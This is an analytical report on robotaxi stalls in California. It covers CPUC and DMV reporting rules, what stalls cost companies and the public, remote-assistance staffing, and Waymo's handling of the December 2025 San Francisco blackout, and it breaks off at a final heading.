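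Companies report stops of 30 seconds or more in monthly figures for the whole fleet. They give the number of cars they had to remove and the number their staff restarted on the spot. They also report the average time staff took to arrive, the average and median length of the stops, and the percentage of stops that ended in removal. The CPUC's list doesn't include the total number of stops, but a reader can calculate it. If a company removed 30 cars in a month and those were 2% of its stops, it had 1,500 stops.

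Each stop of two minutes or more needs its own report, which covers:

- the vehicle, the coordinates, and the times at which the stop began and ended;
- whether the car blocked a travel lane, bike lane, crosswalk, intersection, transit vehicle or emergency crew, or stood within 7.5 feet of a rail line;
- whether it had a passenger or was on its way to one, and whether the passenger's ride reached its destination;
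- any crash report to NHTSA about the same event;
- whether the car resumed on remote guidance or someone removed it, and when any staff set out and arrived.

The CPUC chose a two-minute threshold to capture the stops most likely to be disruptive or hazardous without requiring details of many minor ones. Waymo wanted the rule to cover only stops with a passenger on board. The CPUC refused because an empty car may be on its way to pick up someone, who then has to wait.

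The second part of the definition excludes any stop that the car ends by itself, which Waymo says its cars usually do before a remote worker answers. If a car hesitates for three minutes and then drives off unaided, the stop does not count as a stoppage event, even though it delays the drivers behind as much as a three-minute stop that ends with help. A company can therefore lower its count by answering requests faster or by letting cars proceed alone more often. Faster answers benefit everyone, but letting cars proceed alone may increase the risk of a crash.

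The rules took effect in two stages. From January to March 2025, companies already in the deployment program reported every non-routine stop of two minutes or more, whether or not the car needed help. They did not have to provide fleet figures. The full definition applied from April 1, and the first reports under it were due on August 1, 2025. A drop in reported stops between the first and second quarters of 2025 could therefore come from the narrower definition alone.

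### What the stall reports leave out

The CPUC said it wanted to monitor the causes of stoppage events. Its staff originally proposed requiring a description of each incident, but the CPUC's final list of required details includes neither a description nor a cause. A company can report that a car blocked an intersection for four minutes and resumed on remote guidance without saying whether the car had failed to interpret traffic cones, lost its data connection or detected a bump. The reports can therefore be used to measure how much the cars stall, but not to isolate the stalls that come from uncertainty. The CPUC's staff could fill this gap, because they may add fields to the reporting template without a new decision.

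The official data also lack a baseline for judging whether stalls fell once companies had to report them. San Francisco asked the CPUC to make companies report every unplanned stop going back to the start of driverless service, but the CPUC required data only from January 2025.

San Francisco wanted the CPUC to decide in advance which data companies could keep confidential, and argued that precise locations and license plates should be public. Waymo, Cruise and Zoox preferred the existing procedure, in which a company claims confidentiality for parts of its filing and the CPUC then evaluates the claim. Cruise and Waymo had already made such claims for some of their data on trips, incidents and complaints. The CPUC kept the procedure and put off ruling on what could be withheld, because companies had not yet had a chance to make claims about the new categories of data.

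For crash reports, NHTSA decided in advance that companies may claim confidentiality for only three items: the software version, whether the car was within the conditions it was designed for, and the narrative. The narrative is the item most likely to explain why a car had stopped before something hit it. Even so, the public learns of each reported crash and which company reported it. A company that can keep its stall reports confidential has less to fear from bad publicity about stalls than about crashes, even though it now has to report both.

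### The DMV starts to count immobilizations

The CPUC acknowledged that many of the serious consequences of stalls are for the DMV, federal agencies or local police to handle. The DMV adopted its own reporting rules on April 28, 2026. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists vehicle immobilizations among the new safety metrics, along with system failures and hard braking. Some provisions took effect immediately, but the DMV is phasing in others, so companies did not have to start every new report in April. The reporting duties depend on the type of permit and whether the vehicle needs a driver, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), a law firm's summary.

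The DMV's term "immobilization" may turn out to be narrower than the CPUC's "stoppage event". The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) explains that the term covers only cars operating without a driver, and that the DMV clarified what counts as "manual intervention" after companies asked. Manual intervention includes a person driving the car away or, if the car has no steering wheel or pedals, a remote driver supporting it. If a stop counts only when it needs such an intervention, a car that moves off on a remote worker's advice will appear in the CPUC's data but not in the DMV's. The DMV's count would then be close to the retrieval-only count that the companies proposed in 2023.

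The California DMV also abolished disengagement reports. These had included precautionary and routine interventions, and the DMV concluded that they provided no meaningful insight into safety. It wanted data that reflect "actual performance issues" rather than a company's cautious practices. A count of immobilizations has a similar weakness, because it cannot by itself distinguish a car that could not drive on from one that its company had set to be careful. It does at least measure something that affects other people on the road.

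Stall data could also influence who gets a permit. The California DMV's *Express Terms* (2025), a draft of the deployment rules, required companies applying to deploy driverless cars to submit a summary of every immobilization in the previous 12 months. Such a requirement would give a company still testing its cars good reason to reduce stalls before applying.

### The case that crash reporting made cars stop

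From 2021 to June 2025, a company had to file a federal report if its car broke a traffic cone, but not if it blocked a lane for an hour to avoid hitting one. The 2025 amendment kept this difference, because companies must still report a crash when a robotaxi hits an object, even if the damage is below $1,000.

In the decision model from the previous section, the reporting duty could matter mainly when the likely crash is minor. NHTSA estimates that a crash report takes about two hours of work by engineers, managers and a lawyer, which would cost $300 at an assumed $150 an hour. If a serious crash costs the company $200,000, the report adds 0.15%, which hardly changes the stopping threshold. But suppose the worst likely outcome is a broken cone and a scratch, at a cost of $100, and a stall costs $20. Without the reporting duty, the car should stop if the chance of hitting the cone is above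 20%. With it, hitting the cone costs $400 and the threshold falls to 5%, so a car with a 10% chance of hitting the cone would stop instead of driving on.

Paperwork should therefore matter most where the possible damage is smallest. But a car that can't interpret a scene often can't estimate the possible damage either. The cones might surround an open trench or a road crew, and even a small chance of either is enough for the cost of a serious crash to outweigh the cost of the report.

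The publicity from crash reports may matter more to companies than the paperwork. Companies know that journalists and competitors can download the data, and that a minor scrape counts as one crash, the same as a serious collision. The data don't include the stalls a company accepted to keep its total low. A company that wanted a good record in the only public federal table therefore had a reason to make its cars stop when uncertain.

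Companies' opposition to stall reporting is weaker evidence. It suggests that they expected the numbers to be used against them, but they also objected to the cost. Cruise said that monthly reports would force it to hire people and take staff time away from improving its service, and companies also objected to more detailed reports from the pilot program. Opposing a reporting rule doesn't show that a company designed its cars around the lack of one. None of the arguments that the CPUC summarized in its decision connects a reported number to a choice about when a car should stop.

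### The case that other things mattered more

California would have required some stops regardless of what companies had to report, because a driverless car must be able to reach a minimal risk condition. When Cruise and Waymo expanded, the definition of that condition applied if the driving system failed or a human driver did not respond to a request to take over. The 2026 definition, in the California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, describes a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip "cannot or should not be continued". Companies applying for a deployment permit must also describe how their cars will come to a controlled stop after a dangerous failure. The DMV asks that the car move clear of active lanes "to the extent practicable", so it may stop in a lane if it has no better option.

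This duty explains stops after a failure, but it leaves companies to decide whether confusion about a row of cones counts as a failure. The older definition did not mention uncertainty, while the 2026 wording is broader because a company could argue that a confused car "should not" continue its trip. Both versions share a bias with crash-only reporting. Under the 2026 definition, the safety of a stop depends on the risk of a crash, and neither definition mentions the people stuck behind the car.

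Cruise and Waymo both operated in San Francisco under the same federal order and state rules. Yet an uncertain Cruise car had to wait for field staff, while a Waymo car could get guidance from a remote worker and continue. The shared reporting rules cannot explain that difference, though they could still have made both companies more cautious.

Stopping can also add to a company's crash count. Until June 2025, a company had to report any collision in which another driver hit its stalled car, even if the damage was slight. A company that cared only about its federal crash count would still have wanted to avoid stopping in fast traffic or just past a blind corner. On a quiet street, where a stopped car is unlikely to be hit, the count gave it little reason to keep moving. Since the amendment, companies no longer have to report minor collisions of this kind, so the federal rules now discourage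 stalls slightly less.

That change cannot account for the Cruise stalls of 2022 and 2023, which came before it. It also took effect only 11 weeks after the CPUC's full definition of a stoppage event. The CPUC's definition made stalls in California more visible to regulators, while the other rule made some of their consequences less visible, so it is difficult to attribute any later change in the cars' behavior to either.

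Regulators could also learn about stalls without routine reports. NHTSA reserves the right to open a defect investigation over incidents that involve no crash, and it follows consumer complaints and news coverage. The CPUC's 2023 proposal responded to blocked streets that nobody had officially counted. After that, no company in San Francisco could reasonably have expected its stalls to go unnoticed, although it could still expect that nobody would know the exact number.

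## What does a stall cost the company, and who else pays?

Robotaxi companies have disclosed how many remote staff they use, how often they retrieve cars and how many trips they provide, but they do not publish what a stall costs them. The labor costs, fares, refunds and towing prices below are therefore assumptions, and the totals are rough estimates.

### Remote staff

The roughly 70 remote staff Waymo keeps on duty supported more than 400,000 rides and over four million miles a week in February 2026. Aurora (2026), which operates driverless trucks, told Senator Markey that its remote staff work 12-hour shifts, alternating between three and four days a week. That averages 42 hours a week, so keeping one position filled for all 168 hours takes about four employees. On the same schedule, Waymo's 70 positions would need about 280 people.

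About half of Waymo's remote staff work in the Philippines, according to the company's letter to the senator. If labor costs an average of $25 an hour across both countries, the 70 positions cost $294,000 a week, which is 74 cents a ride or 7 cents a mile. At $15 an hour the cost would be 44 cents a ride, and at $40 it would be $1.18.

A request for remote help that takes 30 seconds of a worker's time at $25 an hour costs 21 cents. Cruise said at an August 2023 hearing that its cars contacted remote staff every time they detected an emergency vehicle (California Public Utilities Commission, *Reporters' Transcript*, 2023). The cars came across 168,000 emergency scenes in the first six and a half months of that year and got through 98% to 99% of them on their own. If each scene led to one 30-second call, the calls cost about $35,000 in total.

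Cruise employed one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars, according to *Shocker* (2023), an article that drew on CNBC's reporting. Waymo's ratio in 2026 was about one to 43. Gizmodo reported that Cruise's cars got help as often as every four to five miles. Kyle Vogt, then Cruise's chief executive, wrote that this level was already so low that "there isn't a huge cost benefit to optimizing much further" (quoted in Slashdot's *Cruise Confirms Robotaxis Rely On Human Assistance Every Four To Five Miles*). His comment is direct evidence that the cost of remote help put little pressure on Cruise to reduce its cars' requests for it.

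The New York Times reported in late 2023 that Cruise had 1.5 operations workers per car. Remote assistants could have been only a small part of that. If it takes four employees to fill each position, one assistant on duty for every 15 to 20 cars means 0.2 to 0.27 employees per car. At $25 an hour, 1.5 full-time workers cost $1,500 per car each week, but it is unclear how much of their work was related to stalls.

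### Lost fares and lost riders

Waymo provides 400,000 rides a week with 3,000 cars, or about 19 rides per car per day. At an assumed fare of $20, a car takes in $380 a day, or about 26 cents a minute.

A short stall often costs less than this because the car has time to spare. *Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles* (Abdelhalim, 2026) analyzes the data Waymo reported to the CPUC on 13.8 million California trips between August 2023 and December 2025. The cars carried passengers for only 54% of their miles. By the end of 2025 they waited about 18 minutes between trips, or nearly six hours over a day of 19 trips. An empty car that stalls for two minutes may just start its next wait two minutes late.

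The loss is larger at busy times. Waymo fulfilled 95.5% of the 3.9 million trips that Californians requested in the last quarter of 2025, according to Robotaxi Tracker's *CPUC Quarterly Reports*. That left about 175,000 unfulfilled. If some of those riders gave up because no car was free, a car stuck at an intersection could have cost Waymo a whole fare.

The cost of riders who don't return is the hardest to estimate. Robotaxi Tracker counts 13 complaints of all kinds per 100,000 trips in the same quarter. If every one of those riders quit, and each would otherwise have brought in $200 of profit, the company would lose less than 3 cents a trip. The true loss could be several times higher because some riders leave without complaining, but even then it would be small next to a $20 fare.

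### Retrievals

General Motors asked NHTSA to exempt the Cruise Origin, a planned shuttle with no steering wheel or pedals, from some federal vehicle standards. While reviewing the request, NHTSA asked Cruise how often it had to retrieve its existing cars and how quickly its staff responded. Cruise blacked out its answers in the public version, as San Francisco officials pointed out in *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (Nicholson, Luttropp and colleagues, 2023).

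Cruise reported at the August 2023 hearing that it had made 177 unexpected retrievals in San Francisco between January 1 and July 18, or about one every 11,500 miles. A passenger was on board in 26 of them. The retrievals took about 14 minutes to resolve. In 62%, the field crew got the car going again on the spot, for example by moving debris out of its way. In 34%, they brought it back to a Cruise facility, and only 1% needed a tow.

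Few of these retrievals had much to do with the car's caution. Cruise attributed 54% to faults in equipment such as doors, windows and tablets, 22% to people who slashed tires or otherwise interfered with a car, and 7% to a loss of service from its own systems. The other 17% happened because overly cautious remote staff told the car to stop when it didn't need to. Cruise said it was addressing this with better training and decision trees. Changing the car's stopping threshold would not have removed this part of the excess caution.

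Waymo reported 58 retrievals with a public rider on board in the first half of 2023, averaging about ten minutes each. The reasons it gave included bad weather and cars that could not find a path before the roadside team arrived, so uncertainty seems to have played a larger part than at Cruise. The two companies' counts aren't comparable, because Waymo left out cars without a public rider.

The table combines these figures with assumed prices. A short stall is one that ends with remote advice.

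| Cost to the company | Short stall, low | Short stall, high | Retrieval, low | Retrieval, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote staff | $0.13 | $7 | $4 | $20 |
| Field crew | None | None | $15 | $80 |
| Tow | None | None | None | $300 |
| Car's lost time | None | $2 | None | $380 |
| Refund and replacement ride | None | $20 | None | $40 |
| Rider's future business | None | $2 | None | $20 |
| **Total** | **$0.13** | **$31** | **$19** | **$840** |

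In the low-cost cases, the car is empty and has time to spare. In the high-cost case for a short stall, the stall lasts ten minutes and ends in a full refund. In the high-cost case for a retrieval, the job takes two field workers and a tow, and the car is out of service for a day.

Most retrievals probably fall nearer the low end. If each one takes a field worker an hour, and a car that goes back to the facility loses half a day, the average cost is about $120, based on how often Cruise's retrievals involved tows, returns and passengers. At one retrieval per 11,500 miles, that is roughly a cent a mile. The 30 or so retrievals that Cruise blamed on overcautious staff would have cost it about $3,600 over six and a half months.

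These costs are for one additional retrieval, and keeping a crew ready costs far more. Cruise retrieved fewer than one car a day, but a 14-minute response requires someone to be nearby at all hours. If it had kept two field workers on duty around the clock at $35 an hour each, with no other work, it would have paid nearly $1,900 per retrieval. A company can cut that bill only when stalls become rare enough that it needs fewer crews. This gives managers a reason to reduce stalls over the long run, but it hardly affects whether a car should stop at a particular set of cones.

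Cruise told the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) that its retrieval rate had fallen to one per 30,000 miles by June 2023, and Waymo said its June rate was 80% lower than earlier in the year. Neither company had to report stalls at the time, so something other than a reporting rule must have driven any improvement. Cost, better software or public criticism could each have done so. Both companies had reason to pick flattering months, because the CPUC was to vote on their expansion three days after they gave these figures.

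Cruise's cars asked for help every four to five miles, or roughly 2,300 to 2,900 times for each retrieval. The chance of a $120 retrieval therefore added only about 5 cents to the 21-cent cost of a request. For a company that expects a crash to cost $200,000, a 26-cent request is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of a crash by even 1 in 770,000.

### What other people pay

On the night of September 30, 2022, a Cruise car nearly hit a San Francisco light rail train at Carl and Cole Streets and then blocked it for seven minutes. According to the City and County of San Francisco, about 140 passengers had to get off. Together they lost at least 16 hours, worth about $330 at $20 an hour. Seven minutes of the car's time and a remote worker's attention would have cost Cruise about $5.

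The $330 does not include delays to people waiting farther along the line. A study of the city's Market Street subway found that a 15-minute delay causes two and a half hours of further delay across the system.

Drivers also lose time when a robotaxi stalls. In August 2023 a Cruise car with an NBC reporter inside stopped diagonally across two lanes of 19th Avenue for 20 minutes. Cruise said the car had met an unexpected construction zone and that stopping safely was better than proceeding. The work on the avenue had begun in 2020. The avenue carries more than 100,000 vehicles a day. If traffic were spread evenly over the day and between both directions, about 700 vehicles would have come up behind the car in that time. A delay of one minute each would add up to nearly 12 hours, or $230 at the same rate.

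The harm to others depends heavily on where the car stops. A stall on an empty street at 3 a.m. may not affect anyone else. Most stalls don't hurt anyone. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024), which closed an investigation into Cruise's braking and immobilized cars, found that none of the immobilizations it reviewed had led to a crash or an injury. Most of the measurable harm is lost time, but there is a small chance of something much worse when a stall delays an ambulance crew.

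San Francisco's fire department had 55 written reports of interference by robotaxis by August 2023, covering driving errors as well as stops. In one case that July, it took 30 minutes to get a Cruise car out of a fire scene. In another, a car partly blocked a lane near a fire engine for 17 minutes. When a robotaxi blocked a fire station, the department sometimes had to send crews from farther away. Police and traffic officers also spent time dealing with the cars, often by standing in front of them. The city didn't log most of those occasions because writing them up would have taken the officers away from their work.

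Hardly any of this shows up in the retrieval figures. Cruise found only two retrievals that involved San Francisco's first responders, and said the responders were able to get around the car both times. Julia Friedlander of SFMTA told the California Public Utilities Commission that the city had recently reviewed a handful of troubling incidents with the companies, none of which had counted as a retrieval or a minimal risk condition. An incident could therefore occupy a fire crew for half an hour while the company lost no more than some remote staff time and had one car run late.

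### Police and firefighters as retrieval crews

TechCrunch identified at least six incidents in which police officers or firefighters had to drive a Waymo themselves, including one at a mass shooting in Austin and one at a California wildfire, according to Machine Herald's *Waymo Robotaxis Force First Responders Into Roadside Assistance Role as Fleet Expands* (2026). That is a tiny number compared with 400,000 rides a week, but these were emergencies in which the responders had other work to do.

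In the Austin case, the first emergency call came at 1:58 a.m. on March 1, 2026. About eight minutes later a Waymo stopped in the middle of Nueces Street and blocked an ambulance, an emergency medical services commander told city officials, as the Austin Chronicle reported. The ambulance took another route. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reports that a police officer in contact with Waymo took nearly a minute to switch off the automated system and drive the car into a parking garage. Waymo said the whole episode lasted under three minutes, and police said it had no serious consequences.

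Waymo sometimes asks police to move its robotaxis. The Verge Today's *In a pinch, Waymo relies on cops and firefighters* (2026) quotes a recording that TechCrunch obtained of a Waymo remote worker telling a 911 dispatcher that the highway patrol had turned traffic around but the robotaxi could not turn. The worker wanted officers to drive the car away.

Waymo can fairly say that emergency services in Phoenix asked for a way to drive the cars, and that it built the feature in response. An officer already beside the car can clear a street sooner than a crew ten minutes away. But Jeanine Nicholson, then San Francisco's fire chief, told the CPUC that taking over robotaxis was not her department's responsibility. Each time an officer moves a car, Waymo saves the cost of sending a worker, and if this happens often enough, it may be able to keep fewer crews on duty.

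Cities also pay for preparation. Waymo had trained more than 900 San Francisco police officers and firefighters by June 2023. Nicholson and colleagues complained that separate training for each company was a burden, and argued that companies, not taxpayers, should cover what the city spends helping them design improvements. They also noted that a human driver who fails to yield to an emergency vehicle faces a $490 fine. That is about four times the estimated cost of an average retrieval.

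### What this means for the commercial explanation

These estimates suggest that companies may not already have had strong financial reasons to avoid stalls. A short stall usually adds less than the price of a fare to the company's operating costs, and when a stall does serious harm, other people bear most of it. Lawsuits and permit problems could still make stalls expensive for the company.

The estimates support the idea that companies accept stalls because they are cheap compared with crashes. They also make it more plausible that reporting rules matter. A stall report that takes an employee ten minutes at $30 an hour would cost $5, more than the company would otherwise pay for many short stalls.

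Companies may care about disruption beyond what it costs them, though. Waymo told the California Public Utilities Commission in 2023 that its roadside teams prioritize cars causing congestion or affecting first responders. A company concerned only with its own costs would have sent crews first to the cars with paying riders.

### How saving on remote staff can lengthen stalls

A company can also cause longer stalls by economizing on the people who end them. Suppose a fleet sends 100 help requests a minute and each takes 30 seconds to answer. That is close to Cruise's 2023 rate applied to Waymo's weekly mileage. On average, 50 workers are busy at any moment. If requests arrive at random, a standard queueing formula gives the average wait as

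P × 30 / (N − 50) seconds,

where N is the number of staff on duty and P is the chance that all of them are busy. The table assumes $25 an hour and handling times that vary randomly around 30 seconds.

| Staff on duty | Weekly labor cost | Chance that all are busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | $252,000 | 12% | 0.4 seconds |
| 55 | $231,000 | 38% | 2.3 seconds |
| 52 | $218,400 | 70% | 10 seconds |
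| 51 | $214,200 | 84% | 25 seconds |

Cutting from 60 workers to 55 saves $21,000 a week, or about 5 cents a ride, and adds only two seconds to the average wait. Cutting four more saves less than another $17,000 a week and makes the wait 11 times as long.

A company that knows its request rate would stop well before that point. If every request kept a car waiting, and each hour of waiting cost the company $16, the cheapest team size would be 55. If each hour also cost other people $48, the cheapest team size counting both costs would be 58. So on an ordinary day, a company that ignores other people's costs would choose a team only slightly too small.

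But if a surge doubles requests to 200 a minute, 55 workers can answer only 110, and the backlog grows by 90 every minute. After ten minutes, a car that asks for help has to wait eight minutes. Avoiding this would take more than 100 workers. Keeping 50 extra on duty all year would cost $210,000 a week, or about 53 cents a ride, and they would have little to do most of the time. The company saves that money on every ride, but when a surge comes, as it did in the December 2025 power failure, much of the delay falls on the drivers stuck behind its cars.

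In its letter to Senator Markey, Waymo said it tracks requests by city, time of day and projected trips to make sure it has enough staff. These forecasts work for a busy Saturday night but are less useful for an unexpected event. Waymo also said its cars now make far fewer requests per mile, so a small team doesn't prove understaffing. But there are some signs of slow answers. Askhoma's *Emergency First Responders Say Waymos Are Getting Worse* reports that Austin officers reached Waymo quickly on the night of the shooting but said it had taken up to three minutes on earlier occasions.

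The company can save the same money by making its cars ask for help less often instead of making them wait longer for it, which can also reduce stalls. Waymo's shift toward more assertive driving may have had this effect, whatever the reason for the shift. Seventy-four cents a ride is a small part of a fare, but it adds up to about $15 million a year, and the total would grow with the fleet if the cars kept asking for help as often.

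## What does the San Francisco blackout of December 2025 show?

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many of its traffic signals. Hundreds of Waymo cars encountered dark signals that evening. Waymo told the CPUC in a January 30, 2026 filing that 829 of its cars had spent time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m.

The city's records are in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which SFMTA filed two weeks later for itself and the police, fire and emergency management departments. The San Francisco Chronicle also obtained the mayor's text messages to Waymo and reported on them in a story that Mass Transit republished as *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).

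| Time (p.m.) | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | Waymo detects the first dark signals | Waymo |
| 2:20 | Firefighters reach the substation, where a Waymo is blocking traffic, and have to move it | SFMTA |
| About 3:00 | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power | Waymo |
| 4:00 | Waymo tells the Chronicle that it is still serving the city | Mass Transit |
| About 5:00 | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal, and answers slow down | Waymo |
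| 5:28 | City staff ask Waymo to move a car that has stopped an ambulance | SFMTA |
| 5:46 | Mayor Daniel Lurie texts Waymo's co-chief executive about a car blocking a fire truck | Mass Transit |
| About 5:55 | Waymo suspends rides | Waymo |
| 6:00 to 8:00 | Reports of robotaxi trouble to the city peak | SFMTA |

Waymo said its cars had no notable trouble with dark signals in the first few hours. The car at the substation may have stopped for another reason.

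Suspending rides did not clear the streets at once, because cars still had to park or return to a depot, often through more intersections with dark traffic signals. Some of the later reports may also have been about cars that had been stuck for a while.

### How many stalls were there?

Waymo's fleet logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area, and more than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. The fleet had 829 cars in the area, so the average was nearly two stops per car. Some accounts of the blackout, including the SFCTA's, incorrectly give the number of stops as the number of stalled robotaxis, at more than 1,500.

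The other stops, 63 at most, ended in a retrieval, and some of those cars were parked out of traffic. Waymo knew of two cars that first responders had moved. The city found at least four such incidents and suspected that its staff had been too busy to record others.

Waymo said that not all the stops involved dark signals. Some cars were stuck in congestion, waiting behind a stationary vehicle or reacting to erratic drivers. It also said that only an expert reviewing each stop could tell whether the car had needed the help it received. The total is therefore an upper limit on the two-minute stalls at dark signals, and there is no published figure for an ordinary Saturday to subtract from it.

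Waymo's cars crossed more than four dark signals for each long stop, even if every one of these stops was at a dark signal. That supports the company's statement that its cars usually coped. But one stalled car can block an intersection for everyone, and the total does not show how long the stops lasted. The CPUC had asked for that information, but Waymo did not include it in its answer.

### What the city recorded

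SFMTA identified 42 robotaxi incidents between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six the Saturday before. A quarter of the 42 involved more than one car. In seven, stalled Waymos blocked public transit vehicles, one for 41 minutes.

That is one reported incident for every 38 stoppage events. The two counts aren't exactly comparable, since one incident can include several cars, but the gap suggests that a regulator would learn little about stalls from complaints alone.

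Dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders between about 3 and 8 p.m. The calls totaled two hours and 36 minutes, mostly on hold, and one lasted 53 minutes. The city's 911 center was handling about 40% more calls than on an average day, though the large majority were unrelated to robotaxis.

The ambulance in the table set out at 5:14 p.m. and lost 40 minutes. Staff called Waymo again at 5:55 to ask when a field crew would come. City officials warned that they could not fully separate the harm caused by the cars from the harm caused by the outage, although the time a dispatcher spent on hold with Waymo is easier to attribute.

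### Why the cars waited

The cars stalled that evening mainly because of a cautious rule, a limited number of remote staff, and a surge of help requests that all had the same cause.

Under the rule, Waymo's cars sometimes request a confirmation check before treating a dark signal as a four-way stop. Jack Stoddard, a lawyer for Waymo, told regulators that the company had designed the procedure to favor asking (CPUC, *Prehearing Conference* transcript, 2026).

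Waymo had been reporting long stops to the CPUC since January 2025, but the rule was still in force that December. Crash-only reporting could help explain such a rule, but a duty to report stalls was evidently not enough to make the company drop it within a year. Waymo claimed confidentiality for its reports, so this is weak evidence about the effect public reports would have had.

Costs more easily explain why Waymo kept the rule. Requests cost little on an ordinary day, so the company had little financial reason to revisit it. Technical limits are a weaker explanation, because Waymo told the CPUC that its cars can confidently recognize inactive signals "in most contexts". William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, argued that the cars could have avoided the jams if Waymo had let them drive without the extra check.

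Cost mainly determines the size of the remote staff, which has about 70 people on duty for the whole national fleet. Mark Gruberg of the San Francisco Taxi Workers Alliance doubted that any company could have enough operators for emergencies, which are unexpected by definition. Crash-only reporting has little to do with how many operators a company employs, except that federal rules imposed no consequence for slow responses from remote staff.

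If Waymo's cars had made all of their 7,000 crossings between 4 and 6 p.m. and asked for confirmation every time, they would have sent roughly 58 requests a minute. Answering them would have kept only 29 workers busy at 30 seconds per request, or 117 if jammed, hard-to-read intersections had raised that to two minutes. So either the requests were tightly bunched, or they took much longer than usual, or few workers were free. Waymo has not published the figures needed to tell which.

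Normally, one car becoming uncertain doesn't make others more likely to do so, but the blackout removed that independence. All the cars ran the same software, so they were likely to hesitate at the same kind of intersection, and each stalled car added to the congestion that made the others uncertain. None of the three explanations accounts for the outage itself, but a company can plan for outages. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at NHTSA, told Axios that this was "not an edge case" because California loses power all the time.

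Experts initially suspected that the cars had lost their cellular connection. Waymo instead attributed the delays to the volume of requests.

Waymo also kept offering rides for nearly an hour after requests surged. Fortune reported that Philip Koopman called the event an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Lost fares seem too small to explain the delay. At the average takings estimated in the previous section, suspending rides an hour earlier would have cost about $13,000, even if all 829 cars had been working. More likely, Waymo's managers were slow to understand what was happening.

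### How the figures became public

Waymo published its first detailed account three days after the outage. It included the 7,000 successful crossings but not the number of stalls.

On January 6, 2026, the CPUC sent companies a list of questions that began with the stoppages. At a conference three days later, Stoddard said Waymo had given regulators preliminary information in confidence but would not publicly disclose the number of stops. He called the number a trade secret because competitors could combine it with a map of the dark traffic signals to work out how heavily Waymo used its fleet. When Robert Mason, the administrative law judge, asked whether even a raw number, such as 75 vehicles, would be confidential, Stoddard said it would.

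Mason then required more work from companies that wanted to keep their answers secret. Under the CPUC's *E-Mail Ruling Party Responses to Questions from January 6, 2026 E-Mail Ruling* (2026), such a company had to file a motion by January 30, support it with a detailed factual declaration, and still give the full answer to the judge and the commissioner under seal.

On the day of the deadline, Waymo disclosed the total number of stops. It called the disclosure voluntary and said it still claimed confidentiality for its quarterly stall reports. It also disclosed that 829 of its cars had been in the area, which is arguably more informative about how it uses its fleet than the number of stops.

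The public learned the figure because a judge asked for it after a highly visible failure, not through routine reporting. The reporting rule still helped, because it had given Waymo and the CPUC a shared definition of what to count. San Francisco still can't get the length or location of each stop, which it wants for disaster planning.

### What Waymo changed

By January 30, Waymo had set up internal alerts for sudden increases in cars' requests about dark signals, so that staff can respond sooner. It could also mark a region as blacked out, which gives cars there more context and reduces their requests. Chinmay Jain, a director of product management at Waymo, told city supervisors in March that during a regionwide outage the cars no longer need to contact remote assistance at dark signals (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

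Marking an area as blacked out can make a car's identification of dark signals more reliable without better cameras. Suppose, with invented figures, that one signal in 100,000 is dark on a normal day, and that the software mistakes one working signal in a million for a dark one. When a signal looks dark, there is then about a 9% chance that it is working and may be red. In a marked area where nine signals in ten are out, that chance falls to about one in nine million. Asking for help therefore makes sense on a normal day but is almost pointless during such an outage.

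The change therefore reduces the estimated risk and need not mean that Waymo accepts more danger. It also casts some doubt on the claim that the cars could not have done better, because they lacked information that the company could have supplied.

Other changes were less definite. Waymo said it had improved its staffing for major incidents but could not tell supervisors how many people it had added, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). At the hearing, Waymo also would not commit to feeding the city's "avoid the area" notices directly into its software.

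### Why the software changed so quickly

Within three days of the outage, Waymo announced that it was updating its fleet, and the new alerts were working within six weeks. Publicity is the explanation that best fits the timing of the announcement. Videos of stranded cars had spread widely by dusk on the day of the outage, and Lurie told reporters two days later that Waymo needed to do better.

Waymo also had a permit at stake. The DMV had approved a large expansion of its California service in November 2025, but the company still needed the CPUC's approval. It applied on January 28, two days before it disclosed the number of stops. San Diego's transit agency protested, citing the blackout. The CPUC's staff ruled that the protest raised issues outside the scope of their review, but in May they asked Waymo for its procedures during "operational disruptions" and for information about unaccompanied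 minors.

The CPUC granted approval on August 14, according to its *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026). Approval took 198 days, compared with 42 and 54 for Waymo's two previous expansions. The questions about minors and a new vehicle model may explain much of the difference. Still, Waymo had good reason to expect that regulators would ask about the blackout. SFMTA said that companies cooperate most with local agencies when a permit decision is pending.

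The direct cost was probably modest. The stops and retrievals cost Waymo about $100,000 by the highest estimates in the previous section. A full day without fares from its roughly 1,000 San Francisco cars would add $380,000. The total is about 6% of a week's fares nationwide. A loss of that size could justify a cheap software change, but it doesn't explain why Waymo announced one within days.

A simpler explanation is that Waymo fixed the problem when it discovered it. The company said its confirmation procedure had worked well in smaller outages. If so, its engineers may not have known that the procedure would fail at this scale, and would have changed it quickly even if the mayor had not been angry.

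The hotline's failure is harder to explain that way. On June 8, 2025, during an earlier emergency, dispatchers called it five times and spent 38 minutes on the phone without an effective response, until the mayor texted Waymo. The same thing happened on a larger scale six months later, during the blackout. A California law passed in 2024 requires companies to let first responders reach a person within 30 seconds, but only from July 2026. So Waymo knew about a failure that had drawn little public attention and did not fix it adequately. This supports the view that publicity matters, although cost may matter too, since a hotline, unlike a software update, needs staff all year.

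The blackout fixes were also narrow. They would not have helped the cars stranded after the July 4 fireworks or those that stalled on flooded streets that November. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Waymo again paused its service in the city when the cars stalled in the flooding.

### What one evening cannot prove

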